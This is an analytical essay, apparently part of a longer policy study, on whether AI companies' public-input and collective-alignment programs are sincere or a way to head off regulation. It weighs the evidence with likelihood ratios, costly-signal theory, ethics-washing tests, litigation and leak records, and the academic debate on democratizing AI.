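A fact is evidence for the preemption motive only if it is more likely when a company has that motive than when it doesn't. Critics often consider only how likely the fact is when the company has the motive. A company trying to head off a law would announce a public-input program while legislators were debating the law, as critics point out, but a company that only wanted help with its chatbot might announce its program in the same month.

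The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a motive. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the company has the motive, divided by the chance of seeing it if the company doesn't. We multiply our starting odds that the company has the motive by this ratio to get the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

A company can have several motives for a program at once, so we test the specific claim that it would not run the program if it had no hope of avoiding binding regulation. The rival claim is that it would run the program anyway, for other reasons.

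### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we start at even odds, a 50% chance that the company has the motive. We then learn that it launched its program during a lobbying campaign. If 60% of companies with the motive would do that, and 40% of companies without it, such a launch is 1.5 times as likely from a company with the motive. The odds rise to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

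Next, an internal memo becomes public in which an employee writes that the aim is to avoid a law. Suppose this would happen at 20% of companies that have the motive and at 1% of those that don't, where an employee might write such a memo just to persuade a skeptical boss. The memo is then 20 times as likely if the company has the motive, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to 30 to 1, and the probability rises to about 97%.

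The memo accounts for nearly all of the increase. By itself it would have raised the probability from 50% to 95%. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who initially gave the motive a 10% chance would raise that to 14% after the launch and then to 77% after the memo.

For a company that deals with lawmakers as often as OpenAI did in 2023, even 1.5 is probably too generous for the launch date.

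Not having seen a memo is weak evidence against the motive if nobody has searched for one. With the numbers above, 80% of companies with the motive and 99% of those without it would have no memo become public, so the absence of one lowers the probability of the motive only from 50% to 45%. It would be stronger evidence if a court opened all of a company's files and found no memo. If 70% of companies with the motive and 5% of those without it had such a memo in their files, finding none would lower the probability from 50% to 24%.

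We can multiply ratios like this only when each piece of evidence adds something new. If a newspaper remarks that a company launched a program during a lobbying campaign, and a professor then quotes the newspaper, the timing still counts as only one piece of evidence.

### Eight tests

| Test | What the preemption motive predicts | What sincere consultation predicts | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
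| Timing | Programs start when a serious bill appears | Programs start when the company faces hard choices about its product | OpenAI's program followed both the debate on the EU's AI Act and the release of ChatGPT |
| Survival when the threat falls | The company cuts the program back | The program continues while the answers are useful | OpenAI's work continued after the US administration changed in 2025, but states went on passing AI laws |
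| Use in lobbying | Lobbyists cite the program as a reason to delay or soften a law | Lobbyists rarely mention it, or report the results whichever side they help | OpenAI left its programs out of three detailed policy documents. Anthropic presented its survey alongside proposals for stricter rules |
| Questions about regulation | The company keeps them off the agenda | The company allows them where they are relevant | OpenAI's sample questions were all about model behavior, but teams could write their own. Anthropic asked about regulation directly |
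| Response when participants ask for a law | The company plays down the request or offers voluntary steps instead | The company passes the request on, or explains why it disagrees | Participants in a 2023 exercise asked for regulation, but OpenAI was then calling for licensing itself |
| Cost and binding force | The program is cheap and the company can ignore the results | The company is willing to bind itself on some decisions | The programs are cheap, and none binds the company |
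| Unwelcome results | The company publishes what helps its case | The company publishes everything of interest | OpenAI has published some awkward findings and some refusals to follow participants |
| Internal documents | Plans name a law or a hostile official | Plans discuss the product, users or legitimacy | No known document from an AI company gives avoiding a law as the reason for such a program |

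On several of these tests, a company that only wants good publicity would behave much like one that wants to avoid a law. Both would prefer a cheap program with no binding force and be tempted to hide bad results. The tests that can separate the two are whether the company uses the program in lobbying, whether the program continues when the threat of regulation falls, and what internal documents show about the company's motives.

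So far there has been only a partial test of whether a program survives when the threat of regulation fades. OpenAI was still running pilot studies in February 2025, a month after the Trump administration's arrival eased the threat of federal regulation, which suggests that this threat wasn't what kept the program going. But OpenAI was also asking for protection from state laws that spring, so it still had reason to fear regulation by the states.

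### When participants ask for a law

OpenAI's first grants mostly didn't cover regulation, for a practical reason. The company limited them to model behavior because it could then change a model as participants recommended and compare the two versions, which it can't do with a law. A company with either motive might have set the same limit, so the limit is weak evidence of which one OpenAI had.

The exercise on AI risks in June 2023 was more open. Participants compared pairs of statements about what it would take to make AI safe for the public, and they could add their own concerns, according to an account of the platform that the Collective Intelligence Project used. OpenAI had agreed in advance to be a "committed audience" for the results, in the Collective Intelligence Project's words. A company determined to keep laws off the agenda would have been unwise to join such an exercise.

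The first finding in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) was "People want regulation. They reject the 'Wild West.'" The second was that people cared more about good governance than about specific risks. But the recommendations were milder. The first four were to monitor the effects of models after release, test whether people rely on models too much, show that the rules for users are enforced, and share data on how people use the models. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, another version of the report, ends the list with public literacy and with creating and empowering forums for public input.

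The nonprofit didn't recommend a law under any of its six headings, although that was what participants most clearly wanted. A simpler explanation than OpenAI steering the report is that the nonprofit was advising a company, so it recommended things a company could do. A demand for regulation can turn into a list of voluntary steps even if nobody is trying to prevent a law.

OpenAI was calling for licensing at the time, so it could accept the main finding without changing its position. A harder test would be for OpenAI to ask a representative sample of Californians about a bill like SB 1047 while opposing it, and to promise in advance to publish the results. None of the best-known programs seems to have done anything similar.

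Some unwelcome results are also better evidence of sincerity than others. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organization, found that speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper had trouble with Tagalog and other Filipino languages. OpenAI included this in its summary of the grants. Publishing a weakness in its own product was candid, but a company worried about legislation could do the same without hurting itself politically. OpenAI's report that some participants were wary of giving developers too much power is better evidence, because an opponent could quote it at a hearing.

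### Why a cheap program reveals little

Statements are easier to believe when lying would harm the speaker. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down or breaks its promise. CSET was writing about how governments and companies can reveal their intentions about AI, but the idea also applies to consultations.

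An action distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones only if the insincere ones must give up more to take it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a consultation costs any company $1 million to run and earns it goodwill worth $20 million. Sincere and insincere companies would both gain, so both would run one, and legislators couldn't tell them apart. Spending $10 million instead wouldn't help, because both would still gain.

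Now suppose a company promises to adopt any rule that two thirds of the participants support. Keeping the promise would cost a sincere company only $5 million, because it already wants to follow the public's views. It would cost an insincere company $50 million, because it would have to make changes it had hoped to avoid. If the goodwill from the promise is worth more than $5 million but less than $50 million, only the sincere company gains by making it, so the promise is evidence of sincerity. If the goodwill is worth $100 million, both companies would make the promise. The more a company stands to gain from looking sincere, the more the promise must cost an insincere company before legislators can rely on it.

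CSET distinguishes four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- A company can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. For a consultation, this might be a promise to adopt certain results or to give written reasons for rejecting them.
- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, such as the money for a large citizens' assembly.
- Installment costs come later. A company could sign a contract to fund an independent panel every year for ten years, including years in which no legislature is considering an AI bill.
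- Reducible costs are paid at the start but can be recovered over time. A company might build an expensive system for collecting public input that eventually improves its products.

OpenAI's original grants were a small sunk cost. Reuters noted in a report carried by The Express Tribune that salaries for AI engineers easily top $100,000 and can exceed $300,000, so all ten grants cost about as much as three well-paid engineers for a year. OpenAI constrained itself slightly by requiring the teams to publish their findings, whatever they turned out to be, but it did not promise to act on them.

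Some promises commit a company to less than they appear to. Facebook promised to treat user votes as binding if turnout reached 30%, but turnout never came close, so the company could safely ignore the results. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what the signal is supposed to indicate. It also raises the question of how a signal's meaning changes once people have an incentive to abuse it. For instance, if critics judged consultations by whether they included a question on regulation, companies could add one worded to produce a mild answer.

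We would expect both sincere and insincere companies to start with cheap programs, since even a sincere company doesn't yet know whether the method works. The cost of OpenAI's first grants in 2023 was therefore very little evidence of its motives. The lack of any binding public say, even over a narrow question, after three years of experiments across companies is more informative. Legal caution could explain part of this, as could doubts about whether a sample of 1,000 people should decide anything for everyone else.

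### How an outsider can judge

Legislators and journalists usually can't see a company's plans, but they can ask how its program works. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) developed such questions for corporate ethics offices. They define ethics washing as advertising a commitment to ethics without acting in line with it. They accept that intentions can matter, but based their definition on behavior because outsiders can observe it.

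Biddle and colleagues call an ethics office symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't change what the organization does. Its staff may be thoughtful and mean well, but they lack power. To have power, an office must help the organization cope with uncertainty, be hard to replace, and be central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and the organization would quickly run into trouble without it.

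One example is a council that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to advise it on matters such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid outsiders who were supposed to meet four times a year, and Google's developers could ignore their recommendations. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of objections to its membership. This doesn't seem to have delayed any of Google's work, which suggests that the council was never central to it.

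Biddle and colleagues then list questions in three groups: whether the office really works to bring the company's conduct into line with ethical values, whether it has power, and whether it has the resources to do its job and is open to scrutiny. Adapted to a public-input program, the most useful ones would be:

- Who chooses the questions, and can participants challenge the assumptions behind them?
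- Which decisions have to wait for the results?
- Has a result ever changed, delayed or stopped something the company wanted to do?
- What would go wrong at the company if the program closed tomorrow?
- Are the budget and staff large enough for the number of decisions that the program is supposed to inform?
- Can employees, contractors and participants criticize the program in public?

OpenAI has a fairly good answer to the third question, because participants' views led to changes in its Model Spec. The question about closing the program is harder for it to answer. OpenAI revised the Spec in February 2025 without the larger study it published that August, and could presumably do so again. By this standard, the program has some influence but isn't central. Meta would have trouble with the third question, because it doesn't say which of its forums' ideas it rejected.

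A program can pass most of these tests and still mislead people. Biddle and colleagues describe ethics offices that have real power but too few staff, apply their principles only when convenient, or help cover up misconduct. A company could faithfully follow its panel's advice on how a chatbot should discuss religion and never ask the panel about the release of a dangerous model. Each consultation would look sincere, but the company would overstate the public's role if it said that the public helps govern its AI.

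They argue that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer such questions in good faith. If it doesn't reply, or sends a link to its advertising, we have some reason, though not a conclusive one, to suspect ethics washing. The same should apply to a company that calls its decisions democratic. But silence is better evidence that a program is hollow than that the company is trying to avoid a law. A company might not reply because its lawyers are cautious, or because nobody has measured what the program achieves.

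Biddle and colleagues also say that government pressure can give an ethics office power. A company that fears penalties needs people who can keep it out of trouble, so other departments have to listen to them. If the same is true of consultations, a program that began because of a regulatory threat may have more influence inside the company than one that began from conviction. A company worried about regulation could then run a program that is not a sham, and the program's influence would not prove that the company's motive was pure.

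### Governments ignore people too

A company that asks for people's views and does nothing with them may still have wanted them. To judge whether it did, we need to know how often organizations with no law to avoid also ignore the views they ask for. Governments are a good comparison because they make the laws.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined three government consultations on AI. Australia asked about safe and responsible AI in 2023 and received 510 submissions. In early 2024 the United States received 326 comments on AI models that anyone can download and modify, and Colombia received 73 on a draft plan for ethical AI. The researchers rated each government on a scale from informing the public to letting it decide. All three informed people, consulted them and acknowledged what they said, but none earned the next rating, "responsive".

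Colombia's consultation lasted nine days. Six days after it closed, the science ministry published a final plan with the same structure and content as the draft, without indicating what had changed. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analyzed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones. In the United States, the official in charge said his agency had "listened to concerns" but didn't say which ones.

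Australia did better. It held roundtables and an online town hall and accepted written submissions. Its interim response linked public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to help design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still didn't consider the government responsive, because they saw no real change in policy. OpenAI's 2025 consultation might well have met this strict standard, since the company changed its Model Spec and gave reasons for some of its refusals.

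Ignoring participants' input is therefore weak evidence that a company has the preemption motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of companies with the motive ignore most of what participants tell them, as do 75% of companies without it. If we initially thought a company was 50% likely to have the motive, learning that it ignored most of its input would raise that probability to only about 55%.

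We can't tell from three consultations how often governments in general ignore the public. The researchers chose these countries partly because their governments publish the comments they receive, and governments that don't may be better or worse at listening. Officials can also have bad reasons of their own to consult people, such as to claim public support for a plan they have already settled on. The comparison shows that ignored input can be explained without a plan to avoid regulation, though ignoring it may still be wrong.

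### Court files and leaks

The best evidence would be internal documents that a company wrote while planning a program, like those that exposed British American Tobacco's reasons for seeking dialogue. Litigation has made some of OpenAI's files public. In *Musk v. Altman*, which reached a jury trial in April 2026, Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the company's founding mission. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the exhibits that became public from 29 April to 1 May. The exhibits mostly concern who founded, paid for and controlled OpenAI, and none of the descriptions mentions a public-input program.

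One exhibit is close to this subject. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed to Musk that five people should govern the new laboratory. The five would decide when it wasn't obvious how to use the technology "for the good of the world". He also mentioned a "regulation letter", apparently a public call for AI regulation.

The email suggests that Altman was interested in regulation long before OpenAI had a product that anyone might regulate, which is slight evidence that his later calls for it weren't just a response to political pressure. It also suggests that public participation wasn't part of the original plan, so OpenAI must have decided to try it later, for reasons we can't learn from the email.

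The absence of a damaging memo from these exhibits means little. The lawyers were arguing about OpenAI's structure and founding promises, so they had little reason to look for documents about consultations, even though OpenAI's nonprofit parent paid for the grants. Even a large number of documents may not settle a question of motive. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" even on the issues the trial was about. The judge said the case would depend on whom the jurors believed.

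Meta's leaked documents are more revealing, though they are about fraudulent advertising. In an article republished by Carrier Management (2025), Reuters described internal documents from the previous four years on the company's response to scam ads. Regulators in several countries wanted Meta to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

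When Meta feared that Japan would require these checks, it removed scam ads, concentrating on those that officials were likely to find. Staff worked out which search terms people in Japan used in Meta's public ad database, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious results. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not impose the checks. In Hong Kong, Meta helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter, and a company lobbyist told colleagues that the final text contained no new commitments.

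A strategy document from November 2024 comes even closer to showing the preemption motive. It suggested that Meta announce a voluntary goal of checking all advertisers "in order to better negotiate with lawmakers", which would also let the company set its own timetable and definitions. Meta's leaders later dropped the idea, and the documents give no reason. A spokesperson denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said that removing scam ads from the database also removes them from Meta's platforms.

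These papers show that some Meta employees saw voluntary measures as a way to avoid or shape binding rules. That makes it more likely that the company's Community Forums had the same motive, but it is weaker evidence than a memo about the forums themselves, because different people may have started them for different reasons. Reuters was investigating fraud, so the fact that it didn't mention the forums isn't evidence either way.

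Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. The most useful witness would be someone who heard executives approve a program's budget and remembers whether anyone mentioned proposed legislation, since the staff who ran the consultation might not have heard that conversation. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. As long as such agreements are common, the absence of former employees describing a plan to avoid regulation is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

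### Comparing countries

Researchers could also learn a lot without secret documents by comparing places where the threat of regulation differs. ChatGPT became available in much of the world at about the same time, but AI bills advanced at different times in different places. If companies consult people mainly because they need help with their products, consultations should have little connection with local bills. If companies want to avoid laws, consultations should become more common where a bill is close to passing and less common once it has passed or failed.

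Meta's response to scams followed the second pattern. A Reuters article collected on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* describes a plan that executives presented to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in October 2024. Meta would concentrate on countries where it feared regulators would act soon, rather than crack down everywhere. It introduced identity checks in Taiwan, where the government had made them compulsory and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. The documents indicate that Meta could have introduced the checks in any country within six weeks.

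To run the same test on public-input programs, a researcher would list every consultation by company, country and date, and record which AI bills were under serious consideration at the time. The list would need to include countries where companies held no consultations. It would also need to record separately where participants live and where the company presents the results, because a lobbyist in Brussels can cite a forum held in Brazil.

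Meta's choice of countries in 2024 doesn't fit the pattern of its response to scams. The company was opposing SB 1047 in California that year, but the five countries in its forum on AI did not include the United States. A sample of Californians would have been more useful against the bill. One forum is too little to generalize from, though, and Meta may have had reasons unrelated to California for wanting public support in those five countries.

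## Does the motive matter if a program can serve as cover anyway?

A legislator who reads a company's report on a consultation rarely knows why the company held it. Knowing the motive would help predict what the company will do next, because a company that consults people because it fears a bill has less reason to continue once the bill fails. The motive also affects how much blame the company deserves. But a program can do good or harm whatever the company's motive.

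A sincere program can displace a law without anyone misleading legislators, because they react to what they see. If the program has respected advisers, committed staff and interesting results, they may be more willing to leave the problem to the company than if it were an obvious sham. A self-interested program can also improve a product. Anthropic took a principle about accessibility for disabled people from its 2023 experiment and applied it to Claude. Disabled users benefit from that even if the company ran the experiment mainly to impress policymakers.

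Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program makes a chatbot better in ways worth $15 million to the public, but makes a law worth $1 billion 2 percentage points less likely to pass. That reduces the law's expected value by $20 million, so the public ends up $5 million worse off, even if the company was sincere. If the program makes the law only 1 point less likely to pass, the public ends up $5 million better off, even if the company was trying to stop the law.

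### Judging the work on its merits

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees with critics that technology companies misuse ethics, but warns that condemning them can turn into "ethics bashing". Ethics bashers reduce ethics to the boards and self-regulation schemes that companies set up, and dismiss moral philosophy along with them. They see moral philosophy as a façade, a rival to political organizing, or ivory-tower theorizing about practical problems. Bietti sees ethics as a form of inquiry that helps people compare policies and judge whether companies should regulate themselves at all.

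It would be the same mistake to conclude from a company's misuse of a consultation that the public has nothing useful to say about AI. Participants in the 2023 exercise on AI risks wanted regulation, and campaigners can quote them regardless of why OpenAI joined. But Bietti defends only the inquiry, not the institutions that companies build around it. Her argument is a reason to read what participants said, but it doesn't justify trusting a company's account of what they approved.

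In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) set aside the question of motive. They reviewed projects that use large language models in democratic decisions, including work by two of OpenAI's grant teams, Recursive Public and Rappler. They preferred to judge company-funded projects on their own terms, though they acknowledged that some people might dismiss them as "democracy-washing". In the projects they reviewed, models summarized what people said, combined opinions into a single statement, predicted how individuals would vote, or moderated discussions. Lazar and Manuali assessed each use against six values that democratic institutions are supposed to serve.

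They thought language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions but could help people find information, organize and hold leaders to account. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adopts the same distinction.

Judging a program by its method can reveal faults that a search for bad motives would miss. In one project, a chatbot interviewed each participant and reduced the conversation to a few values. Lazar and Manuali point out how much this loses, and the loss would be the same if everyone involved were sincere. Judging the method can also reveal strengths. In another project, 84% of participants said that a statement the system had assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". But a lobbyist can still misuse a report produced by an excellent method, so judging the method doesn't address the worry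 that a program can serve as cover.

### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people more directly in decisions about AI. None of his five objections assumes that companies act in bad faith, so they would apply even to a completely sincere company. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) gives the fullest reply.

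Himmelreich first argues that the call rests on weak grounds, because AI doesn't need democratic legitimation of its own. He accepts that coercion or a pervasive impact on people's lives would create that need, but says AI has a pervasive impact only as part of an institution that already has the relevant powers. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that search engines and social networks could not exist or shape so many lives without their algorithms. This reply applies at least as well to a popular chatbot, since the company's power over its users comes from the model.

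He also considers the extra participation redundant because democracies already have institutions that can govern AI. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that any law leaves important choices open. If a law allows generative AI only when its output carries a watermark, voters still haven't decided that companies may replace translators with any system that complies. This is a good reason to have participation as well as law, but no reason to have it instead of law.

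Himmelreich's third objection is that participation takes time, money and connections, which the most marginalized people lack, so the process favors those who are already better off. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants. They would also ask people to help govern AI systems rather than design them, because governing gives people more control and takes less work. They concede that this won't reach everyone. For example, many people who are too ill to work may also be unable to take part.

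He adds that broad participation is "morally myopic", meaning it overlooks some moral problems and creates others. In OpenAI's 2025 consultation, for example, participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot, as OpenAI acknowledged. The best reply is that the survey was at fault. Ovadya and colleagues point to citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people have reached informed decisions on complex problems after hearing from experts. But a well-informed majority can still ignore a minority, so Wielinga and Buijsman want affected groups to have their own representatives.

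Finally, Himmelreich thinks participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it, such as discriminatory hiring software. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that takes affected groups seriously would probably help, though they offer little evidence. Their main answer, which won't persuade readers who care only about results, is that people are owed a say even if the results don't improve, because without one, others control the conditions of their lives and they have no control in return.

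Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment in which people could discuss and change how an algorithm had divided up goods. Participants considered the process fairer than before, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. This supports giving people a say, but it also suggests why a consultation might make a company's existing rules easier to accept. Unlike public-input programs, however, the experiment gave people the power to change the result.

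Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight misconceptions in skeptical arguments of this kind, though they accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks. Himmelreich himself wants more democracy, but in government agencies and executives. If he is right, a regulator would be a better host for a consultation than an AI company.

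### When a company's words bind it

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, give a more hopeful reason not to worry about motive. They argue that the gap between a company's talk of social responsibility and its conduct can stimulate improvement, even if the company never fully lives up to its words. OpenAI began its report on the 2025 consultation by saying that no single institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone, but it alone decided which of the public's proposals to adopt. On this theory, employees and critics can hold the company to that statement.

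*Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), a later paper by the same researchers, sets sincerity aside because a speaker's state of mind is hard to establish and doesn't determine whether the words have an effect, while the audience matters more. BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" promised nothing definite, but people mocked it and used it to press the company to phase out fossil fuels. Corporate responsibility staff have noticed a similar effect, though the evidence here is an insider's impression rather than a measurement. Emerald Publishing reports that Lisa Koep interviewed some of these staff in the UK, Ireland and the US, and one executive described public statements as a "commitment device".

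Talk is less likely to bind a company when it is too vague for anyone to check. According to Christensen and colleagues, some companies are vague on purpose, to deflect criticism without committing to any particular action. Others move early in fields the public knows little about, hoping to preempt outside demands and to set their own understanding of a word such as "engagement" as the common standard. This is close to the preemption motive.

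OpenAI has made both kinds of statement. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that collective alignment helps "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken such a promise. In February 2025, OpenAI also said it wanted much broader public input, which is easier to check. The study it published that August was about the same size as its earlier pilots. Six months is a short time to expand, but critics can keep checking the size of its studies.

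*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that when managers keep repeating ideals that conflict with current practice, employees pay attention at first but later disengage. Improvement, it argues, requires a shift to "agonistic" rhetoric, which leaves room for open disagreement.

This is largely theory, but *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) offers evidence about actual promises. Short and Toffel studied American industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to regulate themselves. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement. According to Ruvinsky's summary of the study in *Virtue or Else*, companies kept their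 promises more because regulators were watching than because regulators threatened them. Short thought activists could provide "another source of surveillance".

AI companies may differ from factories, but the finding suggests that relying on their promises is risky. If a consultation persuades legislators that they don't need to give a regulator the power to inspect AI companies, it removes one of the conditions under which a company is most likely to keep its promises.

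### Wagner's six criteria

Legislators don't have to guess at motives if a program's terms make it hard to use as cover. Wagner was a fierce critic of ethics as a substitute for law, but he agreed that ethics is more than a way to evade it. A company could meet all six of his minimum criteria for serious ethics without proving that it meant well. OpenAI's 2025 consultation meets some of them:

1. **Early and regular engagement with everyone affected.** OpenAI has sought public input repeatedly, but not early. Participants reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each, all selected by OpenAI, and everyone had to be able to read English.
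2. **Independent outside oversight.** OpenAI released its data, so researchers can check part of the work, but an internal review decided what to adopt.
3. **Transparency about why decisions were taken.** This is the program's strongest point, because OpenAI published reasons for rejecting or postponing proposals. It also admitted that people may find a heavily automated process hard to interpret.
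4. **A stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing them.** The Model Spec is public and explains many of its rules, but OpenAI revises it often.
5. **No substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights.** The consultation gave nobody a right they could claim in court. It meets this criterion as long as OpenAI doesn't offer it in place of such a right.
6. **A clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law, and what happens if they conflict.** OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals described the grants as a complement to regulation. The 2025 report has no similar statement.

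The last criterion does the most to prevent a program from serving as cover. A company could state, before it knows the results, that its consultation is no reason to delay or weaken any bill. If its lobbyists then cited the consultation to oppose a bill, their opponents could quote that statement in reply.

### The Democracy Levels

Wagner's criteria barely cover who makes the final decision. Ovadya and colleagues built their Democracy Levels framework around that question, borrowing the idea of levels from self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. The table shows how each level might have worked in OpenAI's 2025 consultation.

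| Level | Who decides | How it might have worked at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone | OpenAI revises the Model Spec by itself |
| 1 | The company, after hearing from the public | OpenAI chooses the prompts, surveys people and decides what to change |
| 2 | The public by default, but the company can amend or veto under rules set in advance | Participants approve new wording, which OpenAI can reject only on grounds it published beforehand |
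| 3 | The public, with no veto | The wording goes into the Spec unless it is illegal or technically impossible |
| 4 | The public, in a process that starts automatically | OpenAI must hold a binding consultation before each major release, for example |
| 5 | The public also controls the process | A system of democratic bodies decides when to consult people, about what and how |

The real consultation was at level 1. OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

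Level 2 would have restricted OpenAI's veto without removing it. The company could still have refused to loosen its limits on tailored political content, but only if it had listed the risk of large-scale targeting as a ground for refusal before seeing the results.

A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to a badly made decision can be risky, so they also assess whether participants are representative, informed and given time to deliberate, and whether the company can commit itself. OpenAI's participants considered answers in isolation, so making their rankings binding could have produced rules that the same people would have rejected after a day of discussion.

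The levels alone don't stop a program from serving as cover, because a company can use different levels for different decisions and share power only over minor ones. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision greatly affects outsiders who can't easily avoid its effects. One of their examples is choosing the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

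### Room to object

Even a well-run panel can make a disputed decision look settled. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public also needs ways to challenge companies outside any consultation. The company controls the agenda, the panel may not include everyone the product affects, and a report that emphasizes consensus can hide who lost. Surveys and votes can miss a threat that only a minority faces, because most people may not recognize it.

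Cohen and Suzor identify three conditions for effective challenges: people must be able to organize, power must be divided, and the public must have independent information. Suppose a company's panel approves its rules for teenage users, but a parents' group thinks the panel should have discussed addiction. The group needs members and money to press its case. It needs someone outside the team that wrote the rules who can hear its complaint and overrule that team. It also needs data from outside auditors, because the company's figures may leave out the problem. Under those conditions, the company will find it harder to tell a legislature that the public is satisfied.

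Contestation has drawbacks too. Organizing takes resources, so the loudest objectors won't always be the people most affected, and businesses can organize as well. Cohen and Suzor don't propose to replace consultation, and they recognize that activists may distrust official channels. In San Francisco, people put traffic cones on driverless cars without waiting for a complaints procedure. But contestation depends less on the company's good will than consultation programs do, so it is a useful check on them.

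### Why would a company agree to this?

One objection is that companies won't volunteer for binding terms. A company that gives up control might fall behind a competitor that keeps it, and its shareholders may see no reason to take the risk.

Ovadya and colleagues reply that sharing power can help a company. If its employees or customers disagree, a company may be unable to make a controversial decision, and a democratic process can settle it. The company can also limit its commitment to share power, for instance to two years. Meta's Oversight Board is a precedent of sorts, since it makes binding decisions about individual posts. Ovadya and colleagues put those decisions at level 4, although the board isn't meant to represent the public and its advice on broader policy doesn't bind Meta. Companies will therefore sometimes accept binding decisions, but they give up far less by accepting a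 ruling on one post than a ruling on whether to release a model.

They also tell companies deciding how much power to share that acting early "can accelerate preferential regulatory outcomes", an incentive that critics will find alarming. This may well persuade executives, but it appeals to something close to the preemption motive. A company might give the public a binding say over its chatbot's tone in the hope of a milder law on safety testing, and the public could gain some real power but still be worse off overall.

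### Participation required by law

A legislature can solve the problem of competition by imposing the same duty on every company. A company also can't easily present a consultation as a generous alternative to regulation if the law requires it.

*Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, 2025) compares the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but aren't binding, with its enforceable articles. It finds that companies that provide or use high-risk systems have no binding duty to involve the people affected beyond informing them. The articles on risk management and on assessing effects on fundamental rights don't mention participation. Only the article on voluntary codes of conduct explicitly suggests it.

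Other laws go slightly further. The EU's data protection regulation requires organizations to seek the views of the people whose data they process when assessing high-risk uses, but only "where appropriate". The US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would require developers to "meaningfully consult" people with a stake in their systems. Ullstein and colleagues argue that companies could already use participation to meet several duties under the AI Act, such as testing systems for weaknesses and assessing their impact. However, the law gives them little incentive to do so.

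Ovadya and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on government regulation alone: companies know more about their systems and can act faster, AI crosses borders, and some governments are themselves undemocratic. These are good reasons to have participation inside companies as well as regulation. But lobbyists can also use the first two to argue for leaving companies alone, so it matters that Ovadya and colleagues consider government action crucial too.

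A duty to consult can also produce empty rituals, like the compulsory planning workshops that Sloane and colleagues described. A useful law would therefore have to do more than require companies to hold consultations. It could have an independent body choose the participants and let them add their own questions, require the company to answer each recommendation in writing by a deadline, and give participants someone to complain to if it doesn't.
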